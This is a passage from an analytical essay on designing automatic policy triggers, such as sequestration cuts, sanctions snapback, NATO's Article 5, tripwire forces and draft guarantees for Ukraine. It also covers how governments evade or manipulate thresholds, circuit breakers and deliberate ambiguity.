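The automatic cuts had to be worse than a compromise for each party separately. Suppose the cuts would do 4 points of political harm to one party and 10 to the other, and an even compromise would do 6 to each. The compromise would do less harm in total, but the first party would prefer the cuts. It would accept only a deal that did it less than 4 points of harm, which would leave more than 8 for the other party. An automatic response therefore gives more bargaining power to whoever minds it least. In 2013 many Republicans preferred the cuts to higher taxes, and many Democrats preferred them to reductions in pensions and health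 care, which were largely exempt from the cuts.

Although the cuts failed as a threat, they reduced spending. Congress eased the spending limits in four later budget deals but never removed them entirely before they expired in 2021. A drafter who designs a response mainly as a threat should assume it may happen, and ask whether it would do more good than harm.

### Size, steps and who pays

A larger response is more frightening, but governments are less likely to carry it out. A $10 billion penalty that they would impose one time in ten has an expected cost to an offender of $1 billion. A $2 billion penalty that they would impose four times in five has an expected cost of $1.6 billion, so the smaller penalty deters more. The EU seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. In 2024 it replaced the 0.2% fine with one of up to 0.05% of national income for every six months that a country fails to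 act.

The new EU fine also grows with time, so ministers don't have to choose between a severe penalty and nothing. Snapback, by contrast, restored all the earlier sanctions at once. Iran began gradually exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, and no single breach was obviously worth ending the whole deal over. The E3 began the dispute procedure in January 2020, then suspended it. A first step that restored only the restrictions on arms might have been easier to use. But Resolution 2231 records Iran's warning that it would treat the return of sanctions "in whole or in part" as grounds to stop keeping its commitments.

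A response is also more likely to last if the people it harms lack the power to stop it. The budget cuts of 2013 forced air traffic controllers to take unpaid leave from 21 April. Flights ran late across the country, and within a week Congress had voted to let the aviation authority move money to end the delays. The same cuts removed about 57,000 children from Head Start, a preschool programme for poor families, and Congress did not restore the programme's funding until the following January. Wheat farmers, like air passengers, got relief quickly because they had legislators' attention.

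Drafters can anticipate this by compensating the groups most likely to be hurt or exempting them in advance. Resolution 2231, for example, protected some existing contracts from retroactive sanctions if the business was consistent with the deal and the earlier resolutions. An exemption written in advance weakens the response by a known amount, while one that legislators add hurriedly after complaints also encourages other groups to complain.

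### How the response ends

Snapback made sanctions on Iran easy to restore, but lifting them now takes an ordinary Security Council resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could veto. Iran therefore can't be sure that changing its conduct would end the sanctions, which weakens its reason to change. The Glenn Amendment had the same fault until Congress added waivers.

An expiry date would solve that problem, but any permanent member could then end the sanctions by vetoing their renewal, as Russia and China did with the experts' mandate. The Council could instead use a reverse vote to end sanctions too. For example, once the IAEA reported that Iran had met a list of conditions, sanctions would end after 60 days unless nine members voted to keep them, with no veto allowed. No single government could then end the sanctions or prolong them indefinitely.

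## How automatic to make a military guarantee

Governments have let sanctions, tariffs and budget cuts take effect without a new vote, but they are much less willing to go to war that way. The best-known military guarantee, Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, is a compromise. The members agree in advance to consider an attack on one an attack on all, but each decides how to respond.

### What Article 5 requires

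Under Article 5, an armed attack on any NATO member in Europe or North America counts as "an attack against them all". Each member must then assist the victim by taking "forthwith" such action "as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Because each ally chooses how to help, one could send an armoured division and another a field hospital, and both could say they had kept the treaty. Some would also have to ask their parliaments before sending troops abroad, which Article 11 allows for.

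NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5* gives two conditions for this duty: an ally must have suffered an armed attack, and it must request or consent to collective action. The treaty sets no procedure for deciding whether these conditions are met. CEPA, a research institute, describes the allies as voting on whether an armed attack has taken place, but by NATO's account they can judge this individually or together. Because NATO's Council works by consensus, a government that refused to recognise an attack could block a joint declaration, but on NATO's reading it could not release the others from their duty to help.

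### Abandonment and entrapment

In 1984 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described two fears that shape alliances. One is *abandonment*, when an ally fails to help. The other is *entrapment*, when an ally drags a country into a war over interests that the country does not share, as many people believed had happened in July 1914. A more automatic guarantee eases the protected state's fear of abandonment but gives its protector more reason to fear entrapment.

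In 1948 western European governments had weak armies and faced Soviet troops halfway across the continent, so they mainly feared abandonment. They had just promised each other "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power" in the Brussels Treaty, and they wanted a similar promise from the United States. The US Senate, which had to approve any treaty by a two-thirds vote, feared entrapment and wanted to protect Congress's power to declare war.

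The State Department's *Minutes of the Fifth Meeting of the Washington Exploratory Talks on Security* (1948) record that Robert Lovett, a senior department official, told the other negotiators early in the talks, in July, that no act of aggression "could automatically bring the United States into war". Canada's Lester Pearson pointed to the Rio Treaty, which countries in the Americas had signed the year before. It treated an attack on one as an attack on all, but it required them to give "assistance", which did not have to mean declaring war.

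By December, according to the State Department's *Report of the International Working Group to the Ambassadors' Committee* (1948), the negotiators had a draft under which each member would take "such military or other action" as "may be necessary". Under that wording, allies could argue that a member had done less than was necessary. The Truman Library's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949) records that in February 1949 Senator Arthur Vandenberg objected that the text left doubt about who would determine what was necessary. He preferred a version without the words "forthwith", "military" and "as may be necessary". His colleague Tom Connally worried about any hint of an automatic declaration of war.

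Vandenberg's eventual solution was to replace "as may be necessary" with "as it deems necessary", which made each ally the judge of its own response. Theodore Achilles, one of the American negotiators, recalled in an interview published by ADST, an archive of diplomats' recollections, that the Europeans thought this removed the essential part of the commitment. The Americans had to admit that these fears "had considerable justification", but replied that there would be no commitment at all unless the Senate approved the treaty. In return, Achilles said, the Americans agreed to insert "forthwith" and "including the use of armed force". The December draft already contained "forthwith", so the Europeans probably kept it from being cut.

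The Europeans were probably right to accept the looser text. The Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations, and a strict guarantee would have protected nobody if the Senate had rejected it. The looser text also limited what senators could do later. Time reported that Secretary of State Dean Acheson told them they could not consistently refuse to arm western Europe once they approved the treaty, though they could still decide how much to send.

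Allies have seldom dragged the United States into a war since then. In 2015, the political scientist Michael Beckley examined 188 American military disputes between 1948 and 2010 and reported at most five in which alliances had arguably drawn the country in. One was the Vietnam War, so even rare cases can do great harm. Beckley partly attributes the low number to loopholes that American negotiators wrote into their treaties, so his count can't show how a stricter Article 5 would have worked.

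### Other ways to word the promise

The Rio Treaty and the European Union's mutual defence clause, Article 42.7 of the Treaty on European Union, divide the decision differently.

| Treaty | What sets off the duty | What each member must do | Who decides how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1947 | An armed attack on an American state | "Assist in meeting the attack" | Each state at first, then a meeting of all of them |
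| Brussels, 1948 | An armed attack on a member in Europe | Give all the aid in its power | The text names nobody |
| NATO, 1949 | An armed attack in Europe or North America | Take the action it deems necessary | Each ally |
| EU, in force since 2009 | "Armed aggression" on a member's territory | Give aid "by all the means in their power" | The text names nobody, but it protects the policies of neutral members |

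The Rio Treaty is the most inventive of the four. Two-thirds of its members can vote to make all of them take milder measures against an attacker, such as cutting off trade or diplomatic relations. Each government still decides for itself whether to use force, the decision that legislatures guard most closely.

As written, the EU clause requires more of members than Article 5 does. France invoked the EU clause in November 2015, after terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris, and every other member promised support. France then had to arrange the help with each government separately, because the EU had no joint command or war plans. NATO has both, and many Europeans rely on it more despite Article 5's weaker wording.

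### September 2001

NATO has invoked Article 5 only for the United States, which had insisted on the loose wording. Edgar Buckley, the NATO official who oversaw the drafting of the decision, began work on the evening of 11 September 2001 without instructions from any member government. Buckley (2006) recalls that a colleague asked whether an airliner counted as a weapon. The drafters also had to distinguish the attacks from the terrorism that Britain, Spain and Turkey had long faced without invoking the treaty. They settled on two criteria, the scale of the attack and whether someone abroad had directed it.

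Nobody could yet prove who had directed the attack, so Buckley's team made the statement conditional. The attack would count under Article 5 "if it is determined" that it had come from abroad. This let the allies show support at once and establish the facts later.

Lord Robertson, NATO's secretary general, sent the draft to Washington the next morning, and President Bush had signalled his support by the time the Council met. Robertson then argued for it in a five-and-a-half-hour meeting and telephoned capitals, according to NATO (2016). The allies answered one by one, according to the American ambassador's account in The Foreign Service Journal (2024). Most said yes, but some ambassadors had no instructions yet and Denmark had to consult its parliament.

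A small group of allies raised the old fear of entrapment and wanted assurance that each country would still choose its own contribution, and that NATO forces would not act without another decision by the Council. NATO's legal adviser confirmed both points in a memorandum, and the Council unanimously approved the statement that evening. Approving Buckley's text had taken less than 16 hours, with no significant changes. The allies could agree so quickly partly because the text did not commit any of them to a particular action.

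The remaining steps took longer. On 2 October an American official briefed the Council on the investigation, and Robertson announced that the attack had come from abroad. RFE/RL (2001) reported that he called the facts "clear and compelling" but said most of the proof had to stay secret. Even then, the United States had not asked NATO for help. Two days later, the allies agreed to eight measures "at the request of the United States", according to *Statement to the Press* (Robertson, 2001). These included sharing more intelligence and opening airspace, ports and airfields to American forces. Seven NATO radar aircraft helped patrol American skies from 9 October until the following May, and NATO ships began watching the eastern Mediterranean later in October.

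The United States started bombing Afghanistan on 7 October 2001 with partners it had chosen itself. Its deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, had told the Council in September that the mission determines the coalition. Buckley thought this was a serious mistake, and says the allies did everything they were asked and were ready to do more. The negotiators of 1949 had worried that allies would offer too little, but in 2001 the United States wanted less than its allies were offering. A commitment to a fixed military response would have required the allies to send forces that the United States had no plan to use.

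### How often allies keep their word

One invocation is too little evidence to judge how reliable guarantees are, so political scientists have studied older wars. In 1980 Alan Sabrosky found that when a state went to war, its allies fought beside it only 27% of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) objected that this counted many allies as unreliable for failing to do things they had never promised. An ally that has agreed to fight Russia doesn't have to fight in a war with Italy, and one that has promised neutrality keeps its promise by staying out of the war. They read the text of alliances from 1816 to 1944, kept only the wars that met a treaty's conditions, and checked whether the allies did what the treaty required. By that measure, allies kept their promises 74.5% of the time.

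Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) took the same approach with newer data that ran to 2003 and found a rate of about 50%, with 66% before 1945 and 22% afterwards. Most of the gap between the two studies therefore comes from the added years. The rest, 74.5% versus 66% for roughly the same period, must come from changes in the data or in how the researchers classified cases.

The 22% figure does not measure how likely a modern guarantee is to be honoured, because attackers usually avoid countries whose allies look certain to fight. Suppose there are 1,000 guarantees, 800 firm and 200 weak, and allies would keep 95% of the firm ones and 20% of the weak ones, or 80% overall. If attackers test 2% of the firm guarantees and 30% of the weak ones, there are 16 wars over firm guarantees and 60 over weak ones. Allies then keep their word in about 27 of the 76 wars, so a researcher who looked only at wars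 would put their reliability at 36%. NATO contributes very little to the figures after 1945 because its European members never faced a Soviet invasion.

The bias can also run the other way. In 1938 France had a treaty to defend Czechoslovakia but instead helped pressure it to give up its border regions to Germany. Czechoslovakia gave in without fighting, so this famous broken promise does not appear in a list of wars.

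These rates also depend on how much a treaty requires. A government can keep a vague promise with a small gesture, so a researcher who checked only whether allies had met the terms of Article 5 could record perfect compliance even if the attacked country got little useful help.

### Troops as a tripwire

A protector can make its response more automatic without changing a treaty by stationing troops where an attacker would have to fight them. The negotiators' joint paper, *Washington Exploratory Conversations on Security* (1948), described the American forces in Europe as valuable because an attack on them would bring the United States "immediately and directly into war". Strategists call such a force a *tripwire* when it is too small to stop an invasion. In 1966, Schelling asked what the few thousand American soldiers in West Berlin could do against the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die,"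 he answered, and he thought their deaths would guarantee that the fighting did not end there.

Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, doubt that small tripwire forces deter attacks. Such a force barely changes the local balance of power, so an attacker may still expect to seize its objective before help arrives. The protector must then decide whether to start a much larger war to retake the territory, and the deaths of a few hundred soldiers may not settle that question. Korea in 1950 fits their argument, since the presence of about 500 American military advisers in the south did not prevent the north from invading. But the United States went to war within days, which the attackers had apparently not expected. The advisers were perhaps too few, and American policy too unclear, for this to be a proper test of a tripwire.

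The theory also assumes that the public will demand revenge. Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested this in survey experiments in which Americans read about a fictional attack on another country. Some versions included the deaths of American troops, but the researchers found little sign that these deaths made people more willing to go to war. Deaths can even lead a government to leave. The United States withdrew its marines from Lebanon within four months of a 1983 bombing that killed 241 American servicemen, though the marines were there as peacekeepers and not to defend a treaty ally.

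Survey answers about a hypothetical war are weak evidence of what a president would do in a real one. Soldiers under attack also return fire, so their government is already fighting before anyone has voted. The objection about the local balance of power is harder to answer, and NATO has partly accepted it. The alliance now has multinational forces in eight countries on its eastern flank, and in 2022 its leaders agreed that these could grow from battalions of about a thousand soldiers to brigades of several thousand. Larger forces cost more, and they increase the risk of entrapment, because the protector's troops are in danger if the host provokes a fight.

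### The guarantees offered to Ukraine

Ukraine has more reason than most countries to read a guarantee closely. When it agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. They promised to help only if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons, and even then they only had to seek action by the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

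In November 2025 the Trump administration drew up a peace plan and a separate draft guarantee in the style of Article 5. Axios published the draft guarantee. In January 2026 the Coalition of the Willing, a group of mostly European governments, made its own offer in a declaration in Paris. The American offer changed again in autumn 2026.

| | American draft, November 2025 | Paris declaration, January 2026 | American offer, November 2026 |
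|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an attack | A "significant, deliberate, and sustained" Russian attack across the armistice line | A future armed attack by Russia | Not stated |
| Who decides | The US president, after consulting allies | A commission would say who had broken the ceasefire, and governments would choose their response | Not stated |
| What follows automatically | Nothing; measures "may include" armed force | Nothing; help "may include" military means | Nothing stated |

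Each adjective in the 2025 condition gives a reluctant president something to dispute. "Sustained" is the most troublesome, because it means waiting to see whether an attack continues while Russian troops may be advancing. The accompanying peace plan was worded more firmly, with all sanctions on Russia to return if it invaded again. But it did not specify how, and every EU member must agree to EU sanctions. To guard against entrapment, the plan would cancel the guarantee if Ukraine invaded Russia or fired a missile at Moscow or St Petersburg without cause.

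In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Ukraine and its partners had discussed a more precise arrangement. A Russian breach of the ceasefire would bring a warning and a Ukrainian military response within 24 hours. If the fighting went on, coalition forces would join, and a larger attack would bring in American forces after 72 hours. This timetable would make delay easy to see, but each government would still have to order its own troops to fight.

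By the autumn, the offer was less clear. On 20 October, Ukraine and the United States recorded joint proposals for an Article 5-style guarantee, to be passed to Moscow, according to 24 Канал's *США пообещали Украине гарантии безопасности на уровне 5-й статьи НАТО* (2026). A month later, President Trump's envoy, Jared Kushner, said Russia had accepted such a guarantee. President Zelenskyy then asked how the United States and Europe would respond to a new attack, as Euronews' *Zelenskyy asks US to clarify Article 5-like guarantee* (2026) reports. His government had not yet seen a written commitment, according to Zoria's *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine* (2026).

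The process for approving a US security guarantee for Ukraine may be a bigger obstacle than the guarantee's wording. *США запропонували складний процес затвердження гарантій безпеки для України* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site h.ua, reports an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, that Congress and Russia would both have to approve the guarantee. Trump would also have to conclude that it served American interests and was unlikely to be triggered. The institute warned that these requirements could delay protection for a long time or prevent it.

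Requiring Russia's approval would give the most likely attacker a say over the promise meant to deter it. In the 2022 peace talks, Russia asked to be one of Ukraine's guarantors and proposed that they act only if all of them agreed, which would have let it veto help for Ukraine against a Russian attack. Trump's requirement is harder to judge, because a guarantee that deters attacks is unlikely to be used. But if the United States will sign only because it expects never to have to fight, Russia has reason to doubt that it would fight.

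Before a meeting of foreign ministers on 2 December, six NATO diplomats said that a vague promise to Ukraine, followed by a weak response to a new Russian attack, could damage trust in NATO's own Article 5, which protects existing allies, according to h.ua's *Європейські союзники НАТО вимагають конкретизувати гарантії безпеки для України* (2026). Ukraine's ambassador to NATO, Alyona Hetmanchuk, asked for a binding treaty with set procedures for responding to an attack, along with joint war plans, regular exercises, and equipment and units stationed in Ukraine in advance. Article 5's credibility comes more from measures like these than from the treaty's wording, but Russia has consistently rejected foreign troops in Ukraine.

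Eric Ciaramella, a former Russia and Ukraine analyst in the Biden administration, argues that Ukraine should stop seeking an Article 5-style guarantee (reported in Dougherty 2026, *NATO Security Guarantees for Ukraine Were Never Credible*). One alternative would follow the Rio Treaty in making only measures short of sending troops binding. If a commission found that Russia had attacked, partners would have to release weapons stored in advance near the border. EU members could keep their sanctions in law but suspend them for a few months at a time, so that they would return unless every member agreed to another suspension. Each government would still decide whether to send troops, but would have to do so within, say, 72 hours. Governments would be much more likely to carry out these measures than to honour a vague promise to go to war. But Russia has been fighting under sanctions and against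 Western weapons since 2022, so the prospect of more of both might not deter it.

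## Preventing evasion and manipulation of the threshold

A government can defeat a threshold by stopping just short of it, dividing one large act into small ones, falsifying or reclassifying the measurement, hiding the evidence, or deliberately triggering the response to harm someone else. The wording of the American draft guarantee for Ukraine, for example, would have let Russia avoid a response by making its attacks smaller or shorter.

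### Staying below the threshold

Staying just below a threshold is often what the drafters wanted. A country that keeps its deficit at 2.9% of GDP to avoid a penalty at 3% has obeyed the rule. Staying below the threshold is evasion only when the act does much the same harm as one above it.

*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) argues that states in a crisis look for ways to take as much as possible without openly firing on the other side. One of its two main cases is the Berlin blockade. In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals to the western half of Berlin, which American, British and French troops occupied. An attack on those troops could have started a war, but a blockade left the Western powers to decide whether to fight. They also found a way to act without firing. They flew in supplies, which the Soviet Union could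 have stopped only by attacking the aircraft.

The gradual version of this is known as "salami tactics", after a Hungarian communist leader who boasted of slicing away his rivals' parties. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, compared it to the way a child gets around his parents' order to stay out of the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades without going deeper, and soon his parents are asking him not to swim too far. Schelling thought every commitment has a level below which nobody would act on it, and that this level is usually unclear. No country starts a war, for example, because a few drunken soldiers stray over its border. An aggressor can therefore begin with a small intrusion and call it a mistake if it meets resistance. If nobody objects, the intrusion becomes a precedent for a larger one.

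Each slice is usually a *fait accompli*, a limited gain that a state takes without permission, betting that the other side will not fight to get it back. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, counted 36 seizures of islands since 1918. Only one, Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982, led to war, and no third country fired a shot to defend any of the victims. He had earlier found that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 were in a "gray area", either an island between two countries or a stretch of unclear border. He has since extended his data to 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. Large conquests have become rarer, but small seizures have continued, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026).

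These figures fit Schelling's account, but they don't prove that unclear thresholds cause seizures. A remote island may be worth so little that its owner wouldn't fight for it even if the border were clear. The tactic is also risky, since Altman finds that misjudged seizures have started many wars since 1945.

*Salami Tactics* (2021) describes how Russia divided a large act into small steps, separating Abkhazia and South Ossetia from Georgia, then Crimea from Ukraine, and moving border fences inside Georgia little by little. Russia need not have planned every step from the start, because early successes can create later opportunities. In the article's model, a government accepts a loss if retaliating would cost more than the present and future losses it expects to prevent. Suppose each step costs the defender $1 billion, and retaliating would cost $4 billion but reverse that step and prevent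 any more. Retaliating over the first step is worthwhile only if the defender expects more than three others to follow. The aggressor therefore has good reason to present each step as the last. Hitler, for example, justified annexing Austria as national self-determination.

### False figures and hidden missiles

A government that has already crossed a threshold may still be able to change the measurement. EU countries are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of national income, and they report the figures themselves to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. In March 2004 Greece reported deficits of 2% or less for each of the previous four years. By September, after questions from Eurostat and an audit by a newly elected Greek government, the revised deficits for all four years were above 3%. In three of those years, the largest correction was for military spending that Greece had not recorded.

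| Year | Earlier figure (% of national income) | Later figure (% of national income) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 2001 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 2002 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 2003 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| 2008 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| 2009 | 3.7 (forecast) | 15.4 |

The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) describes how the problem returned. In April 2009 Greece reported a deficit of 5.0% for 2008. It raised this figure to 5.6% on 2 October, two days before an election, and to 7.7% on 21 October, after a change of government. Its forecast of the 2009 deficit rose from 3.7% in the spring to 12.5% in October. According to the news agency MNI, Eurostat put the 2009 deficit at 13.6% in April 2010 and at 15.4% in that year's final revision in November.

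Part of the increase for 2009 was real, because the economy was in crisis and the government had overspent in an election year. But the Commission found deliberate misreporting. The statistics office had altered another agency's figures on EU grants, and Greece had left out about €1 billion of hospital debts that the office's survey had found. When Eurostat asked about these debts in April, Greece sent official documents certifying the amounts it had reported.

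Greece's false figures of March 2004 hid a breach of the limit. Its false figures of April 2009 understated a breach but didn't hide it, because the reported 5.0% was already above the limit, and EU ministers told Greece that same month to correct the breach. A trigger with a single threshold can therefore still work when a government greatly understates a large breach, but a response that depends on the exact figure will be distorted.

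Governments and companies can avoid a trigger without inventing numbers. American administrations avoided automatic budget cuts by making optimistic forecasts, and an AI developer could choose tests that are unlikely to reveal a dangerous ability.

A government can also hide the act itself. In September 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union shipped them in secret, and American officials discovered them only in October, when a spy plane photographed the launch sites. Schelling thought Soviet leaders had long been using salami tactics in Cuba and had apparently not realised that American patience was limited. The secrecy gained the Soviet Union a few weeks, but it also made the missiles hard to present as innocent once Kennedy had the photographs.

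### Setting off the response on purpose

There is no well-documented case of a government deliberately meeting the condition of an automatic trigger so that the response would harm someone else. The nearest cases are staged pretexts. On 31 August 1939 German agents faked a Polish raid on a German radio station at Gleiwitz, and Germany invaded Poland the next day. Hitler had already decided to invade, so the raid did not trigger the invasion. But a state whose allies are automatically committed to defend it could fake an attack on itself to draw them into a war.

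The Greek figures include a milder example of pushing a number upwards. In October 2009 the finance ministry, under the new government, told the statistics office to add €2.5 billion of hospital debts, about 1% of national income, to the 2008 deficit. The ministry gave no evidence that the debts belonged in that year. It may have had an honest reason, but a new government can gain by moving debts into its predecessor's accounts.

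### When a threshold brings on the event

A known threshold can cause trouble even if nobody cheats. In January 2016 China introduced a stock-market "circuit breaker", a rule that stops trading after a large price movement. If an index of 300 major shares fell 5% below the previous day's close, trading would stop for 15 minutes, and if it fell 7%, the market would close for the day.

The index fell through both limits on 4 January, the rule's first day in force. It reached the second limit seven minutes after trading resumed from the 15-minute halt. On 7 January it fell through both limits again, and the trading day ended after about half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that day (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*).

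Deng Ge, a spokesman for the regulator, said the rule was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). In a translation printed by Økonomisk Ugebrev, the regulator also acknowledged a "magnet effect", in which some investors sell early because a limit is near and so help the market reach it.

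Chen, Petukhov and Wang built a model to explain this effect, and later published a fuller version with Hao Xing, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024). In the 2017 version, two groups of investors disagree about how fast dividends will grow. While the market is open, the share price lies between the two groups' valuations, and the richer group has more influence on it. The optimists borrow to buy extra shares. This is safe only while they can sell quickly if prices fall, so they have to repay their loans before trading halts. They sell shares to do this, and only the pessimists are left to buy them.

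Suppose the optimists have 80% of the money and value a share at $110, while the pessimists value it at $90. The open-market price would be about $106, but it would have to be $90 when a halt closed the market. The optimists expect this drop, so they start to sell as soon as a halt looks likely, which makes the halt even more likely. The effect is strongest when the pessimists have little money, because the price then has further to fall.

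Price records from before a circuit breaker existed will understate how often it will halt trading. Regulators who rely on those records may set the limit too close to normal prices.

The evidence outside China is mixed. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the four economists tested their model on American futures prices from 2013 to 2020. They found that as the market approached a limit, prices swung more widely, further falls became more likely and trading increased. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, Dong, Chen and colleagues studied nine halts in six countries in March 2020. Prices also moved faster as a limit approached, but in most cases trading volume fell, which looks more like a shortage of buyers than a rush to sell. The two days in China can't settle the question, because the market might have fallen by 7% without the rule.

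Other triggers can have a magnet effect if people can escape the response by acting early, and if doing so pushes the measurement towards the threshold. A rule that froze a bank's accounts when its reserves fell below a set level would probably have this effect, because depositors would hurry to withdraw their money first. The oil embargo that the League considered in 1935 would not have had this effect, because Italy could stockpile oil to weaken an embargo without making one more likely.

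### What the remedies cost

Salami tactics are less useful if the other side counts acts cumulatively. If an alliance added up all the land an aggressor had taken over ten years, dividing one seizure into ten would gain nothing. In the earlier example, four slices would bring the total loss to $4 billion, the cost of retaliating. But by then the first three might be impossible to recover, and going to war over the fourth alone would look disproportionate. Cumulative counting therefore suits sanctions better than war, because sanctions can grow a little with each act. Counting this way also makes the rule less clear, since members have to agree on which acts belong to the series and who was behind them.

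A clause covering acts designed to avoid the rule, like those in many tax laws, can deal with tricks that drafters did not foresee, such as Russia's use of soldiers without insignia to seize Crimea in 2014. But someone has to judge what an act was designed to do, which takes time and gives a reluctant decision-maker an excuse to say the purpose is unproven. Effects are easier to judge. A treaty could say that an invasion has occurred if any armed group with foreign support holds a town for 24 hours, whatever its members wear. The alliance would lose a day, and might still have to argue about whether the group had foreign support.

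Altman calls a clear public warning "no panacea" against land grabs and thinks that tripwire forces, troops stationed on the spot, are often the best deterrent. He also warns that sending them can provoke the other side, and that American tripwires may not be worth their risks and costs.

Using several measurements makes falsification harder only if the evader doesn't control them all. A government that hides spending still has to borrow the money, so a false deficit should show up in its debt figures unless it falsifies those too. In 2004, Greece turned out to have understated both its deficit and its debt for 2003, the debt by more than 7% of national income. Lenders' records would have been a better check than another figure from the same government.

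Drafters also have to decide what happens when measurements disagree. If every measurement must cross its threshold, an evader can prevent the response by falsifying just one. Letting any single measurement trigger the response makes false triggers more likely. With three independent measurements that each have a 5% chance of a false trigger in a year, the chance of at least one is about 14%.

Inspection was only partly effective in Greece. Eurostat's visits in 2008 led Greece to raise its reported 2007 deficit from 2.8% to 3.5%, which took it over the limit. Yet ten visits between 2004 and 2009 failed to reveal the full extent of the interference. If each had had an independent 30% chance of doing so, all ten would have failed less than 3% of the time. But every visit had the same limitation, because Eurostat could examine only statistical matters and had no power to audit the accounts behind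 them. The Commission had asked in 2005 for routine visits to every country and a general right to information, but member governments granted it less.

Unannounced inspections would give officials less time to prepare false records, though inspectors would still need the right to see the real ones. The threshold would remain almost as clear, but a response that had to wait for the inspectors' findings would be slower. Governments also dislike exposing military and commercial secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of another at short notice, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Insiders may provide evidence of manipulation more quickly. In October 2009 the head of Greece's statistics office repeatedly contacted Eurostat to complain of political interference.

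Penalties for concealment have to be large if detection is unlikely. Suppose a response would cost a government $2 billion, and inspectors would catch it hiding a breach one time in four. To make hiding the breach more expensive on average than responding, the penalty would have to exceed $6 billion, in addition to the $2 billion cost of the response. If inspectors would catch it half the time, a penalty of just over $2 billion would be enough, and other governments are more likely to impose the smaller penalty.

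It may also be easier to punish a government for misreporting than for the breach it concealed. In 2015 the EU fined Spain about €19 million because the Valencia region had misreported its health spending. A year later, it set Spain's fine for the deficit itself at zero. Proving that a false figure was deliberate or seriously negligent takes time, so the main response should not wait for these penalties. The penalties can also discourage new governments from correcting their predecessors' figures, since their country would have to pay for it. Both of the big Greek revisions came after a change of government. Exempting governments that come forward voluntarily would help.

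Drafters can also replace a single threshold with a range over which the response gradually increases. Suppose a country with a national income of €200 billion faces a fine of 0.2% of that income for any deficit above 3%. Its government can avoid a €400 million fine by reporting a deficit of 2.9% instead of 3.1%. If the fine rose steadily from zero at 2% to 0.2% at 4%, the same false report would save only €40 million. A circuit breaker that slowed trading gradually might similarly give investors less reason to rush. But the response would begin earlier, more governments would have a small reason to adjust their figures, and there would be no single point at which everyone could agree that the rule had been broken.

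Another version sets a precise threshold at random within the range and keeps it secret, so that nobody can safely stop just short of it. Schelling suggested something similar, an occasional "booby trap placed at random", for states that can't set up reliable tripwires. Some responses would then follow trivial acts. Outsiders would also suspect officials of choosing the number after the event, unless the officials had left it in a sealed record with a third party.

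## Stating the line openly or leaving it vague

A government that keeps its threshold secret is using *deliberate ambiguity*, which means leaving part of a commitment unstated on purpose. It can be vague about only the condition, so that others don't know which acts would bring a response, or only the response, so that others don't know what the government would do.

| | Response stated | Response left vague |
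|---|---|---|
| Condition stated | Glenn Amendment: a nuclear test brings listed sanctions | Taiwan Relations Act: coercion of Taiwan brings "appropriate action" |
| Condition left vague | US coup clause: aid stops if the military played a "decisive role" | NATO on cyber attacks: some could count as an armed attack, and each ally would choose its response |

### Why governments draw clear lines

An adversary that misjudges where the line is may start a war that neither side wanted. Benson's *Constructing International Security* lists wars that scholars have blamed on vague commitments. In July 1914 the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, would neither promise Germany that Britain would stay neutral nor guarantee help to France and Russia. In 1990 the United States gave Iraq mixed signals before Iraq invaded Kuwait. These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because a list of wars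 leaves out the cases where a vague commitment kept the peace.

A public line also makes backing down more damaging for a leader, and in Fearon's model this makes the threat believable. Schelling thought any loophole the other side could see would weaken a threat.

### Why governments leave them vague

If a threshold is published, an adversary knows how much it can do safely, which encourages salami tactics, a series of small acts that each stay below the threshold. If the threshold is vague, even a small act carries some risk. Vagueness deters small acts only while the adversary thinks they might draw a response, and it learns more about where the line is each time one goes unanswered.

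Vagueness can also restrain an ally. In 1954 Communist China began shelling Quemoy, an island just off the mainland that Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government controlled from Taiwan. The United States then signed a treaty to defend Taiwan, the nearby Pescadores and "such other territories as may be determined by mutual agreement". The treaty left unclear whether this included Quemoy, because American officials feared that Chiang would use a firm promise to draw them into a war on the mainland. Since both sides started skirmishes, they would also have struggled to tell who was to blame. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called the policy "deterrence by uncertainty".

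Benson classifies 259 alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter attacks on a member. Of these, 74 promised help unconditionally, 139 promised it only if an outsider started the conflict, and 46 did not clearly oblige anyone to fight.

Leaving the line vague also lets a leader fit the response to the event. Allies dislike this freedom because the leader can use it to do nothing.

### Promising help with some probability

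Benson treats an ambiguous commitment as a promise to help an ally with some probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that an adversary would gain 40 from attacking the ally if the protector stayed out and lose 60 if it intervened. The adversary will attack only if it thinks the chance of intervention is below 40%. The ally would gain 20 from provoking a war if the protector intervened and lose 30 if it didn't, so it will provoke one only if it thinks the chance is above 60%. A chance between 40% and 60% therefore restrains both, whereas a promise of guaranteed help would restrain only the adversary.

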